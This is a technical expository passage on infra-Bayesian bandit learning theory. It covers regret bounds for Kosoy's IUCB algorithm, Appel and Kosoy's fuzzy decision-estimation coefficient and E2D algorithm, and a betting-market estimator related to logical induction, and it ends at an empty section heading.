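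A small sine is harmful because the learner can test only whether the average outcome is close to the line, but its reward depends on how close the average is to the part of the line inside the disc. If the line is tangent to the disc, that part is a single point, and a point on the circle can be 0.005 from the line but 0.1 from the point of contact. In general, the distance to the part inside the disc can be up to 1/σ + 1 times the distance to the line.

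In many natural models, the sine is not a problem. When there are finitely many outcomes, it is never zero for a single hypothesis and arm. It equals 1 if the hypothesis fixes one probability or one conditional probability, such as the share of very late deliveries, and it is at least 1/n if the hypothesis fixes the probabilities of n logically independent events.

### The regret bound

Let C be the difference between the largest and smallest possible reward. Kosoy proves that the maximin regret of IUCB is at most

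Õ( (R/σ) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √T + D_Z² · C )

The number of arms does not appear in the bound because IUCB only takes arms that are optimal for some hypothesis, so the set of relevant arms is no larger than the set of hypotheses. A similar bound holds with high probability as well as on average.

A medical example from the same paper shows how large these numbers can be. Every month a doctor chooses the doses of several medicines for a patient who may have symptoms A, B and C. The probability of A is a known function of the doses and one unknown number. The probability of C depends on which of A and B are present, with one unknown number for each of the four combinations. Symptom B is unpredictable. Here D_Z = 10, D_W = 5, R is at most 12 and σ = 1, so the coefficient of √T is about 4,600 before constants and logarithms. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, regret cannot exceed 2T, and the bound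 improves on this only after about five million monthly prescriptions. A sharper bound in the thesis, for finite sets of outcomes, reduces the number of prescriptions to somewhat under a million. The theorem therefore shows how fast regret grows, but it doesn't indicate how well the algorithm would perform over one patient's lifetime.

Kosoy's thesis shows that the same algorithm has regret proportional to log T, which is much better than √T, if the hypotheses have a positive gap g. A sufficient condition is that, under every hypothesis, the guaranteed reward of the best arm exceeds the best-case reward of every inferior arm by at least g. The hospital example does not meet this condition, since corridor 2 guarantees 0.4 and corridor 1 can yield up to 0.6. The coefficient of log T grows with R²/σ², D_Z⁴ and 1/g.

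### How the proof works

The first step is to show that the true hypothesis probably stays in the confidence set after every cut. Nature may choose a new distribution in each round, but the expected outcome always satisfies the true equations for the current arm. So the errors from inserting the actual outcomes into those equations have mean zero, whatever happened before. Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of such errors can stray from zero, implies that after τ repetitions the average outcome is within order 1/√τ of satisfying the equations. An error of this size in the outcome corresponds to a misfit at most R times as large in θ, so η has to be proportional to R. It also has to grow with D_W^(5/6) to cover all the equations at once.

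The second step bounds the regret in one cycle. Since the optimistic hypothesis promises at least the true maximin value, and the reward changes no faster than the outcome, the regret is at most τ times the distance from ȳ to the nearest outcome that the optimistic hypothesis allows. By the argument about the tangent, this distance is at most of order 1/σ times the misfit. Until the stopping rule takes effect, the misfit is below 2(D_Z + 1)η/√τ. The regret of a cycle is therefore at most of order

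(1/σ) · D_Z · η · √τ

plus at most C for its last round.

To count the cycles, Kosoy uses the volume of the confidence set's convex hull. Each cut makes the set much thinner in one direction. Halving the width might not be enough, because in many dimensions that may remove almost no volume. For example, cutting off the top half of a ten-dimensional cone's height removes only 0.1% of its volume, while cutting off the top ten elevenths removes 39%. The stopping rule includes the factor D_Z + 1 to guarantee that every effective cut removes at least 13% of the volume.

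After D_Z log T such cuts, up to smaller factors, the set must be extremely thin in some direction. The proof then drops that direction and repeats the argument in one dimension fewer. This can happen at most D_Z times, so the number m of cycles with substantial regret is of order D_Z², up to logarithms. The lengths of these cycles add up to at most T, so the sum of their square roots is at most √(mT), or about D_Z√T. Multiplying this by (1/σ) · D_Z · η from the second step gives the bound.

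### What no algorithm can avoid

R and the sine have no counterpart in the usual theory of linear bandits. Lower bounds in Kosoy's thesis show that some dependence on both is unavoidable, although the exact powers remain open. The table compares the powers in IUCB's bound with the smallest that these results permit in a bound that grows as √T.

| Quantity | Power in the bound for IUCB | Smallest power permitted |
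|---|---|---|
| 1/σ | 1 | 1/2 |
| R | 1 | 1/3 |
| D_Z | 2 | 1 |
| D_W | 5/6 | none known |

The lower bound for the sine uses outcomes that are mixtures of a blank and a point y in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. The arms are unit vectors x, and the reward is x · y, or 0 for a blank. Each hypothesis is a unit vector u and requires, roughly, that u · y be at most 1/2. Kosoy turns this inequality into an equation by requiring the probability of a blank to be about α(1 − 2u · y), which is proportional to the slack in the inequality. The sine is of order α.

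The best arm is −u, which guarantees about −1/2. Nature can answer any arm x that is not very close to −u with the point −(1/2 + δ)x, for some small δ. The learner then loses δ per round, and the point is the same whatever u is, so only the blanks carry information about u. If α = 1/T, there is a chance of about 5% that no blank occurs in the whole run. In that case the learner has to search the sphere for −u, and the number of small patches that cover a sphere grows exponentially with d. The resulting regret is at least of order

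T^((d − 3)/(d − 1))

The exponent is 0.5 for d = 5 and 0.9 for d = 21, so a bound that ignored the sine could not have a fixed exponent below 1 that holds in all dimensions, even though R = 1 throughout this construction. As α approaches zero, the blanks disappear and only the inequality remains. For the same reason, IUCB cannot simply drop the requirement that hypotheses consist of equations.

For R, the thesis uses the disc with the rotating line, where D_Z is only 2 and σ = 1. When λ is much larger than √T, the regret of every algorithm, averaged over the possible hypotheses, is at least of order

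min { λ/√T, T }

With λ = T^(3/2), this is linear in T. The learner is searching for an arm within a tiny angle of perpendicular to θ, and pulling other arms barely helps it find one.

IUCB's clearest weakness is the factor of D_Z² in its regret bound. An ordinary linear bandit with D features has σ = 1, R ≤ 2 and D_W = 1, so Kosoy's theorem gives a bound of Õ(D²√T). Dani, Hayes and Kakade had already achieved Õ(D√T) in 2008 and proved that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Appel and Kosoy later reduced D_Z² to D_Z for robust linear bandits by applying a general theory that does not require linear structure.

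Neither result provides an efficient algorithm. Running IUCB requires finding the best worst-case reward over all arms and all surviving hypotheses at the start of each cycle, and the largest misfit in the confidence set after every round. Kosoy's analysis places no limit on the computing time between rounds.

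## A general measure of how hard a class of set-valued models is to learn

Kosoy's algorithm for linear bandits is optimistic, so it only takes arms that would be best under some surviving hypothesis. This can be very inefficient in other classes of models. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example, illustrated here with 1,024 ordinary arms and ten extra ones. Each extra arm gives a reward of either 0 or −1, and the ten results together encode the number of the best arm in binary. No extra arm is ever the best choice, so an optimistic learner ignores them and searches through the 1,024 ordinary arms. A better learner tries each extra arm a few times, reads off the number and has almost no regret afterwards.

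The regret a learner must incur on a class of models therefore depends on which actions are informative and how much reward the learner loses by taking them. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) measures this trade-off for any class. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for ordinary models, which assign one distribution to each action. Appel and Kosoy extended it to set-valued models.

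### Hellinger distance

The coefficient relies on a measure of how hard it is to tell two distributions μ and ν apart, the Hellinger distance D. For finitely many outcomes o,

D²(μ, ν) = ½ Σ (√μ(o) − √ν(o))² = 1 − Σ √(μ(o) ν(o))

D² is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outcome in common. (Foster's papers leave out the factor ½, so their D² goes up to 2.) For success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, D² is about 0.005. The sum Σ √(μ(o) ν(o)) multiplies over independent observations, so after 200 deliveries it falls from 0.995 to 0.36, and D² rises to 0.64. As a rule of thumb, telling two distributions apart takes about 1/D² observations. A difference of 0.1 is easier to detect at the end of the scale. For probabilities of 0 and 0.1, D² is about 0.051, about ten times as large, because a single success rules out a probability of 0.

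Foster and Rakhlin explain why this distance suits the theory. When it is small, no statistical test can reliably tell the two distributions apart, which is the property required to prove a lower bound on regret. The distance is also useful for designing algorithms because standard forecasting methods can keep it small.

### The coefficient for ordinary models

Let f_M(a) be the expected reward of action a under model M, and v(M) the highest such value. Let M̄ be a reference model, which one can think of as the learner's current estimate, and let E_p be the average over actions drawn from a distribution p. For a class H of models, Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, define the constrained DEC as

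dec_ε(H, M̄) = min over p of max over M in H of { v(M) − E_p[f_M(a)] : E_p[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε² }

The maximum covers only models that a learner drawing its actions from p could hardly distinguish from M̄. The learner wants a p that keeps regret small even under the worst of these models. Other models matter less, because the learner will soon be able to distinguish them from M̄ using the data. The natural choice for ε is about 1/√T, because T rounds are just enough to detect an average D² of 1/T.

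Suppose the hospital robot estimates that both corridors succeed with probability 0.5, but one of them might be better by Δ. If the robot always takes corridor 1, it learns nothing about corridor 2, which could be better by as much as 0.5. If it splits its deliveries evenly, half of them test the better corridor, where D² is about Δ²/2. The average D² over all deliveries is then about Δ²/4, which stays within ε² if Δ is at most 2ε. The robot takes the worse corridor half the time, so it loses an average of Δ/2 per delivery, which is at most ε. Any uneven split gives a higher maximum loss, so the coefficient is about ε. With ε = 1/√T, the total loss over T deliveries is about √T. For A arms with normally distributed rewards, Foster and Rakhlin show that the coefficient is at least ε√(A/2) and derive the familiar lower bound of order √(AT).

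For ordinary models, the theory is nearly complete. Suppose dec_ε denotes the coefficient at the hardest reference model and |H| the number of models in the class. Foster, Golowich and Han prove that, up to logarithmic factors, every algorithm has regret of at least order T · dec_ε for some model in the class, with ε close to 1/√T, and that some algorithm achieves T · dec_ε with ε close to √(log |H| / T). For bandits, *Tight Bounds for γ-Regret via the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Glasgow and Rakhlin, 2023) removed a logarithmic factor from the lower bound. The remaining gap is the log |H| term, which comes from estimating the model and appears only in the upper bound. The gap matters in linear bandits with d features, for example, where the lower bound that Foster and colleagues derived from the coefficient in 2021 is √(dT), while the optimal rate is d√T.

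### Three changes for set-valued models

From here on, f_M(a) is the lower expectation of the reward under M(a), and v(M) is the maximin value. The reference model M̄, which Appel and Kosoy call a belief, may also be set-valued.

They first replace the distance. A set-valued model can mimic a belief if it allows everything that the belief predicts, even if it also allows much else. The one-way distance from a credal set Ψ to a credal set Φ is

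D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν)

This distance is small when Ψ nearly fits inside Φ. Suppose the robot believes corridor 2 succeeds with probability 0.5, and the model allows [0.4, 0.8]. The distance from the belief to the model is 0, because 0.5 lies in the interval. In the other direction D² is 0.051, because the model also allows 0.8. A belief of 0.3 lies outside the interval, and its D² to the nearest allowed value, 0.4, is 0.0055. Every belief is at distance 0 from a model that allows every distribution. This does no harm in the hospital, because such a model guarantees nothing, so the robot can't have regret against it.

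The next change is to the reward that the formula subtracts from v(M). For an ordinary model, this is the reward that M predicts for the learner's actions. A set-valued model predicts only the worst-case reward, and the true reward may be higher. If corridor 1 of the hospital has a true success probability of 0.65, a robot that takes it has a regret of 0.4 − 0.65 = −0.25 per delivery, not 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The algorithm doesn't have access to the true probability, so Appel and Kosoy subtract the reward f_M̄(a) that the belief predicts. A belief that predicts too high a reward then makes regret look too small, and the analysis has to account for this separately.

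The last change softens the cutoff at ε². Foster, Golowich and Han have an algorithm for the constrained DEC, but it did not carry over well to set-valued models, mainly because Appel and Kosoy could not bound the regret against models too far from M̄ to count as near-mimics. In the fuzzy DEC, such models still count, but with reduced weight. Let w assign a non-negative weight to each model, with a total of at most 1. Then

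decᶠ_ε(H, M̄) = min over p of max over w of { Σ w(M) (v(M) − E_p[f_M̄(a)]) : Σ w(M) E_p[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε² }

where both sums run over the models in H. A model whose expected squared distance is 2ε² can have a weight of at most 1/2, so half of its regret counts.

In the two-corridor example, the belief predicts a reward of 0.5 whatever the robot does, so a model in which one corridor is better by Δ has regret Δ. With an even split and ε = 0.01, a model with Δ = 0.02 barely gets full weight and contributes 0.02. A model with Δ = 0.04 has four times the squared distance, so its weight is 1/4 and it contributes 0.01. The fuzzy DEC is therefore about 2ε, which is twice the constrained DEC but of the same order.

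The coefficient of the whole class, decᶠ_ε(H), is the maximum over all beliefs M̄. Allowing set-valued beliefs does not increase this maximum. Replacing each credal set in a belief with its member that has the lowest expected reward leaves the regret unchanged and can only shrink the distances to the models, so any model close to the original belief is also close to the new one.

The soft cutoff can come at a price. Appel and Kosoy show that, for a compact class, the fuzzy DEC equals

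min over γ ≥ 0 of [ max(dec°_γ, 0) + γε² ]

where dec°_γ is the offset DEC, which subtracts a penalty for distance instead of imposing a limit:

dec°_γ = min over p of max over M of { v(M) − E_p[f_M̄(a)] − γ E_p[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] }

The fuzzy DEC therefore has a single exchange rate γ between regret and information. The constrained DEC for ordinary models has no such restriction and is sometimes much smaller. Foster and Rakhlin describe a problem with T² arms, one of which is better than the rest, and an enquiry that earns no reward but reveals the best arm with probability 1/√T. With 10,000 rounds, that probability is 1%, so a few hundred enquiries will almost certainly find the best arm. For this problem, the constrained DEC leads to a bound of order √T, up to logarithms. Any fixed exchange rate leads to a bound of at least order T^(3/4), and by the identity above, so does the fuzzy DEC.

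### From estimates to decisions

The algorithm that goes with the coefficient is called Estimations to Decisions, or E2D. It leaves the statistics to an estimator, which turns the history so far into a belief. The user fixes T, a failure probability δ and a number β that bounds the estimator's error. Each round then has four steps:

1. Obtain the current belief M̂ₜ from the estimator.
2. Compute the distribution pₜ that attains the minimum in the fuzzy DEC for M̂ₜ and the surviving models, with ε² = β/T.
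3. Draw an action from pₜ and observe the outcome.
4. Discard every model M for which the sum of E_p[D²(M̂(a) → M(a))] over all rounds so far exceeds β.

Unlike an optimistic learner, E2D will take an action that is certain to be poor if what it learns is worth the loss. In the binary example, it would try the ten extra arms. Step 2 is a minimax problem over the whole class, and Appel and Kosoy do not claim that a computer can solve it quickly.

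The regret bound involves two properties of the estimator. Its inaccuracy is the sum over all rounds of the expected squared distance from the belief to a true model M:

Σₜ E_p[D²(M̂ₜ(a) → M(a))] ≤ β

Its optimism is the total amount by which it overestimates the learner's reward. If θₜ(a) is the distribution that nature really uses for action a in round t, then

Σₜ E_p[f_M̂ₜ(a) − f_θₜ(a)] ≤ α

Each bound has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, for every true model and every environment consistent with it.

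Low inaccuracy implies low optimism for ordinary models, but not for set-valued ones. In an example of Appel and Kosoy's, a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some arm, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is inside the model's set, so the inaccuracy is 0, but the optimism grows by 0.1 per round. Averaging past outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because if the reward in corridor 2 drops from 0.8 to 0.4 halfway through T rounds, a running average overestimates the robot's reward by about 0.14T in total.

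### Why regret stays low

Appel and Kosoy's upper bound on the maximin regret of E2D is

2T · decᶠ_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

The proof is short. Take a true model M, and split the regret in round t into two parts:

(v(M) − E_p[f_M̂ₜ(a)]) + E_p[f_M̂ₜ(a) − f_θₜ(a)]

The second part adds up to at most α. Each of the estimator's two bounds fails with probability at most δ, and a failure adds at most T to the regret, which explains the term 2Tδ. From now on, we assume both bounds hold, so E2D never discards M.

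Let dₜ be the expected squared distance from M̂ₜ to M in round t. If dₜ is at most ε², one can give M the full weight of 1 in the definition of the fuzzy DEC, so the first part of the regret is at most decᶠ_ε(H). If dₜ is larger, M can have a weight of ε²/dₜ. The first part times this weight is at most decᶠ_ε(H), so the first part itself is at most (dₜ/ε²) · decᶠ_ε(H). Both cases satisfy

v(M) − E_p[f_M̂ₜ(a)] ≤ (1 + dₜ/ε²) · decᶠ_ε(H)

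The distances dₜ add up to at most β. Summing over all rounds therefore gives (T + β/ε²) · decᶠ_ε(H), which is 2T · decᶠ_ε(H) because ε² = β/T.

With a hard cutoff, this argument would give no information about rounds in which dₜ exceeds ε², and the limit on the sum of the distances would allow this to happen in almost every round. The proof doesn't use any special property of Hellinger distance, so other measures of misfit can replace it, as Appel and Kosoy do for robust MDPs.

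For example, suppose the fuzzy DEC is 2ε, T = 10,000, δ = 0.01, β = 10 and α = 500. The values of β and α are close to what Appel and Kosoy's estimator achieves for a hundred models. Then ε is about 0.032, and the three terms are roughly 1,265, 500 and 200. Their total is about 0.2 per round, which is a weak guarantee when rewards lie between 0 and 1. But if δ shrinks as 1/√T, every term grows only as √T, apart from logarithms, so the bound is close to 0.02 per round after a million rounds.

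### The lower bound and the gap

In the other direction, Appel and Kosoy prove that no algorithm can do well if the coefficient shrinks too slowly. Suppose that decᶠ_ε(H) shrinks more slowly than ε^p for some p between 0 and 1. Then, for every algorithm, the regret against the worst model in the class is at least of order

T · decᶠ_r(H), with r = (T ln T)^(−1/(2(1 − p)))

If the coefficient scales as ε^q, p can be any number between q and 1, and values close to q give the strongest result. The lower bound then grows almost as fast as T^(1 − q/(2(1 − q))), while the upper bound grows as T^(1 − q/2). The table ignores constants, logarithms and estimation error.

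| Coefficient scales as | Lower bound | Upper bound | Regret after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | inapplicable | T^(1/2) | up to 1,000 |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | 1,000 to 32,000 |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(3/4) | T^(5/6) | 32,000 to 100,000 |
| ε^(1/10) | T^(17/18) | T^(19/20) | 464,000 to 501,000 |

The gap arises because r has to be much smaller than 1/√T. In the proof, the algorithm first plays against the hardest belief M̄. For each near-mimic M, nature then uses the distributions in M that are closest to M̄, so the algorithm behaves almost as it did before. Its regret per round is at least the coefficient decᶠ_r(H) minus an error of order √(T ln T) · r, which accounts for the change in its behaviour. The error must be smaller than the coefficient. If the coefficient is √r, then r must be about 1/T, and the lower bound is T · √(1/T) = √T. With r near 1/√T, it would have been T^(3/4).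 If the coefficient is proportional to r, the error is larger for every r, and the argument fails.

Foster and Rakhlin avoid a similar restriction for ordinary models by following the algorithm only until it has accumulated a certain amount of regret. Appel and Kosoy's proof has no such step. Some evidence suggests that their upper bound is closer than the lower bound to the optimal regret. For ordinary bandits whose arms are points in d dimensions, and where the expected rewards of two arms differ by at most the distance between them, the coefficient scales as ε^(2/(d+2)). Foster and Rakhlin show that the optimal regret for these bandits grows as T^((d+1)/(d+2)). Two dimensions give ε^(1/2) and T^(3/4), and four give ε^(1/3) and T^(5/6), which match the column of upper bounds. Ordinary models are a special case of set-valued ones, so the lower bound is too weak at least for these classes.

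### Power-law learnability

Despite the gap, the two bounds are enough to determine whether a class is learnable. Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm, which may depend on T, has regret of order at most T^x for a fixed x below 1, whichever model in the class is true. This is stricter than requiring sublinear regret, since a class whose best possible regret is T/ln T is not learnable in this sense.

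Suppose the coefficient is at most proportional to ε^p for some positive p, however small. Suppose also that an estimator exists for which β grows no faster than T^s and α no faster than T^u, with s and u below 1, when δ shrinks as a power of T, say T^(−y). E2D then has regret of order T^x, where x is the largest of

1 − p(1 − s)/2, u and 1 − y

All three exponents are below 1, so the class is learnable. Harder estimation makes the rate worse but does not prevent learning. If p = 1 and β grows as √T, the first exponent is 3/4, compared with close to 1/2 for a logarithmic β.

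If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, for example as 1/ln(1/ε), the class is not learnable. This follows from the lower bound, because its exponent approaches 1 as q approaches 0. The last row of the table shows that the upper and lower exponents have almost met by then. The lower bound can thus be far too weak for easy classes and still identify the impossible ones. An example is a class that contains the bandit problems above for every dimension d. Each dimension on its own is learnable, but the exponent (d + 1)/(d + 2) comes arbitrarily close to 1, so no single exponent works for the entire class. (A coefficient that keeps switching between fast and slow decay as ε shrinks could escape both results.)

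The condition on the estimator is needed only for the positive result. If both β and α can be sublinear, a class is learnable exactly when its fuzzy DEC decays as a power law. Without such an estimator, a small fuzzy DEC does not guarantee learnability, because the learner might be able to explore efficiently but unable to form accurate beliefs from its observations. For finite classes with finitely many outcomes, Appel and Kosoy meet the condition with an estimator modelled on a betting market, for which β is logarithmic in the number of models and α is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

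## Estimating a set-valued model with a betting market

E2D needs an estimator that is accurate and not too optimistic. A running average of past outcomes is usually accurate. All of nature's distributions for an action lie in one convex set, so their average does too, apart from chance errors in the data. But the average is too optimistic when the success rate in corridor 2 drops halfway through the run.

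In the toy case with a guaranteed reward of at least 0.7 and an actual reward of 0.8, an estimator that corrects itself only when its prediction falls outside a true model's set can predict 0.9 forever. So the estimator also has to compare predicted and actual rewards. And since there may be far more actions than rounds, it has to use data about one action to learn about others, which it can't do by keeping a separate average for each action.

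### Bettors and prices

The Robust Universal Estimator (RUE) of Appel and Kosoy does all this with an imaginary prediction market. The market price of an outcome is the probability that RUE reports for it. A bettor is a number, called its wealth, and a rule for updating it. The market has one bettor for each model in the class H, a pessimistic bettor that gains when the reward is lower than the prices implied, and a uniform bettor that bets that all outcomes are equally likely.

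Total wealth is 1. Each model's bettor starts with 1/(2|H|), the pessimistic bettor with almost 1/2, and the uniform bettor with a tiny remainder. For each action a, RUE chooses the price distribution μ that minimises

Σ 2w(B) · D²(μ → M_B(a)) + w(P) · κ · E_μ[r(a, o)]

Here w is wealth, P is the pessimistic bettor, and the sum runs over the other bettors B, where M_B is the model that B bets on. κ is the smaller of √(ln 2 / T) and 1/2. The sum pulls the prices towards the credal sets of the models backed by wealthier bettors, and the last term lowers the predicted reward a little. The prices are ordinary probabilities, even though the models are sets.

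When the learner has taken action a and seen outcome o, RUE multiplies the wealth of each model's bettor by

√(ν(o)/μ(o)) + D²(μ, ν)

where ν is the member of M_B(a) closest to μ. The uniform bettor follows the same rule, with the uniform distribution as ν. The factor for the pessimistic bettor is

1 + κ (E_μ[r(a, o′)] − r(a, o))

where the expectation is over an outcome o′ drawn at the market prices. If the prices already lie inside M_B(a), then ν = μ and the factor is 1, so a model that has no objection to the prices stakes nothing.

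### One update by hand

Suppose the robot will make 76 deliveries through one corridor, so that κ is about 0.0955. One model puts the probability of a punctual delivery at 0.8 or more, the other at 0.2 or less. Their bettors have 1/4 each and the pessimistic bettor has 1/2, if we neglect the uniform bettor. For a price p between 0.2 and 0.8, the closest members of the two sets are 0.8 and 0.2. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

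¼ (√0.8 + √0.2) (1/√p − 1/√(1 − p)) = κ/2

The solution is p = 0.45. Without the pessimistic bettor it would be 0.5.

The squared distance from the price is 0.068 for the first model and 0.037 for the second. If the delivery is punctual, the first bettor's factor is √(0.8/0.45) + 0.068, or about 1.40, and the second's is √(0.2/0.45) + 0.037, or about 0.70. The pessimistic bettor's factor is 1 − 0.0955 × 0.55, or about 0.95.

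| Bettor | Wealth before | After a punctual delivery | After a late delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least 0.8" | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 |
| "At most 0.2" | 0.250 | 0.176 | 0.311 |
| Pessimistic | 0.500 | 0.474 | 0.521 |
| Total | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

RUE then computes new prices from the new wealth. The price of a punctual delivery rises to about 0.57 in the first case and falls to about 0.35 in the second.

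### Why no bettor can profit for ever

The total is 1 after either outcome because of how RUE sets the prices. Imagine moving the prices slightly towards certainty that o will happen. The quantity that RUE minimises then changes at the rate

Σ w(B) (1 − factor of B if o happens)

where the sum now includes the pessimistic bettor. At the minimum this rate is zero for every o, so the bettors' total wealth after the update equals their total wealth before it.

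This argument requires every price to be positive, and the uniform bettor is included only to ensure this. If some outcome had price zero, raising the price to a small x would reduce the uniform bettor's term by order √x and increase the other terms by at most order x, so no price can be zero at the minimum.

Since total wealth never grows, a bettor that starts with wealth w can't multiply it by more than 1/w over the whole run. So if a certain kind of error in the prices would make some bettor steadily richer, the error has to stop or shrink.

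For inaccuracy, take a true model M, and let dₜ be the expected squared distance from the belief to M in round t. Nature draws the outcome from some θ in M(a). Because ν is the member of M(a) closest to μ, moving from ν towards θ can't reduce the distance to μ. Writing this condition as a derivative gives

E_θ[√(μ(o)/ν(o))] ≤ Σ √(μ(o) ν(o)) = 1 − D²(μ, ν)

The left side is at least the expected value of 1/factor. So the reciprocal of this bettor's wealth shrinks in each round, on average, by a factor of 1 − dₜ or less, whichever distribution in the set nature uses. It starts at 2|H| and can't fall below 1. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its mean, the product of all the factors 1 − dₜ is at least δ/(2|H|) with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms, and using −ln(1 − x) ≥ x, one obtains the inaccuracy bound

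Σₜ dₜ ≤ ln(2|H|/δ)

The bound does not depend on the number of rounds. For δ = 0.01 it is 9.9 for a hundred models and 19.1 for a million, close to what Bayesian updating achieves with ordinary models. It holds for every true model at once, but dₜ is an average over the actions the learner might take in round t, so prices for actions it never considers can stay wrong.

For optimism, let xₜ be the predicted reward minus the actual reward in round t. The pessimistic bettor can at most double its wealth, so the sum of ln(1 + κxₜ) is at most ln 2. Since ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z² for z between −1/2 and 1/2, it follows that

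Σₜ xₜ ≤ (ln 2)/κ + κT = 2√(T ln 2)

With a larger κ, the pessimistic bettor would profit sooner from an overestimate, but it would also lose more to fluctuations in the reward. The chosen κ balances the two terms. Azuma's inequality converts the rewards that happened into expected rewards, at the cost of one more term, and the optimism bound is

√T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

For δ = 0.01, this is about 470 after 10,000 rounds and 4,700 after a million. When corridor 2 gets worse halfway through, the running average overestimates the total reward by about 1,400 over 10,000 rounds and 140,000 over a million.

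In the toy case, RUE never predicts 0.9. If "at least 0.7" is the only model, its bettor doesn't bet against any price from 0.7 upwards, so the pessimistic bettor determines the price, which starts just below 0.7. The arm's true reward is 0.8, but underestimating it is harmless because the regret bound for E2D penalizes only overestimates. If the class also contains the true model "between 0.75 and 0.85", that model's bettor gains until the price is close to 0.75.

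### The connection with logical induction

Setting prices so that nobody can get rich from them is an older idea. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) consider a sceptic who bets on a yes-or-no event. The sceptic first announces how much to bet at each possible price, and a forecaster then sets the price by announcing a probability for the event. If the bet varies continuously with the price, the forecaster can always keep the sceptic's capital from growing. If the bet is zero at some price, the forecaster chooses that price. Otherwise the sceptic bets on the same side at every price, and the forecaster chooses 1 if the sceptic is betting on the event and 0 if the sceptic is betting against it, so the sceptic cannot win anything.

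*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Traders bet on the statements while a theorem prover gradually settles them. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it.

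Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, extended the method to sequences of observations and credal sets. In one example, every second bit of a sequence copies the bit before it, and the remaining bits follow no known rule. If the list of models includes this regularity, the forecasts come to predict the copies, whatever the other bits do. The theorem covers any countable list of models and gives convergence with probability 1, but it gives no rate and the setting has no actions. RUE has an explicit error bound and works while a learner is choosing actions.

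Appel and Kosoy say in *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, the post announcing their paper, that the result establishes "a tight connection" between infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant induction, another name for logical induction. The learner computes its beliefs much as a logical inductor does, then acts on them by an infra-Bayesian trade-off between reward and information. Both theories grew out of work on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows, and Appel and Kosoy find it encouraging that they fit together. They add that a fuller treatment would need metacognition. RUE and logical induction set prices in the same way, but RUE only has to withstand a fixed list of bettors, while a logical inductor has to withstand every efficient trader.

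### Infinite classes and fattened models

If H contains infinitely many models, ln(2|H|/δ) is infinite. The usual remedy is to choose finitely many models in H such that every model in H is close to one of them. Two models are close if they are within Hellinger distance ε for every action, in both directions. The covering number N(H, ε) is the smallest number of models that suffices.

Suppose the true set-valued model M is not on the list, but its nearest neighbour N is. Nature's distribution lies in M(a) but may lie slightly outside N(a), in which case the bettor for N isn't guaranteed a profit. Appel and Kosoy therefore replace N with a fattened model, which allows every distribution within ε of N(a). The fattened model contains M, so it is true, and RUE can run on the finite list of fattened models. This step isn't available for ordinary models, because a single distribution can't be enlarged.

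A belief inside the fattened set can be up to 2ε away from M. After squaring and adding up over T rounds, the inaccuracy is at most

2 ln(2N(H, ε)/δ) + 8Tε²

for whichever ε makes this smallest. The optimism bound does not change. With ε = 1/√T, the last term is only 8.

How the first term grows depends on the dimension of the class, defined as

limsup ln N(H, ε) / ln(1/ε) as ε → 0

The formula for dimension printed in Appel and Kosoy's paper has N(H, ε) in the numerator, but their bounds require log N(H, ε). For example, the ordinary models of a coin with unknown bias form a class of dimension 1. Covering this class takes about 560 models for ε = 0.001 and ten times as many for ε = 0.0001, so its dimension would be infinite without the logarithm. For a class of dimension d, the inaccuracy is of order d log T + log(1/δ), the same as for ordinary models.

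### A better bound for robust linear bandits

In a robust linear bandit, D_Z numbers describe a hypothesis, D_W linear equations define its credal sets, and R and the sine σ measure how strongly errors spread. For finitely many outcomes and ε below 1/e², Appel and Kosoy prove that

decᶠ_ε(H) ≤ 16 (1/σ + 1) R √(D_W D_Z) · ε ln(1/ε)

The proof uses a minimax theorem to assume that the learner knows how likely each hypothesis is before it acts. The learner draws a hypothesis at random and takes the best arm under it. Its regret under a hypothesis M then depends on how much its belief violates M's equations at M's best arm, while its information comes from the violations at the best arms of all the hypotheses.

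Consider all hypotheses whose squared violation, averaged over the arms the learner might draw, is at most h. For each arm, take the largest squared violation among these hypotheses. By linearity, the hypotheses can differ in only D_Z independent directions, so the average of these maxima is at most D_Z · h. The violation that causes regret is therefore at most about √(D_Z · h), which explains the factor √D_Z in the coefficient.

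The estimator contributes another √D_Z. The class has dimension at most 2D_Z, so the inaccuracy β is of order D_Z log T, and E2D uses ε = √(β/T). Up to logarithms, the regret is then of order

T · (1/σ + 1) R √(D_W D_Z) · √(D_Z/T) = (1/σ + 1) R D_Z √(D_W T)

The bound for Kosoy's algorithm IUCB has a factor of D_Z² where the bound for E2D has D_Z. One factor of D_Z in the IUCB bound comes from the number of cycles and the other from the stopping rule, and E2D has neither cycles nor a stopping rule. The power of D_Z in the E2D bound is the best possible, since ordinary linear bandits already require it.

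The explicit constants are large, however. With the values from the medical example (D_Z = 10, D_W = 5, R = 12 and σ = 1), the bound falls below the trivial bound of T only after trillions of rounds.

### Computing time

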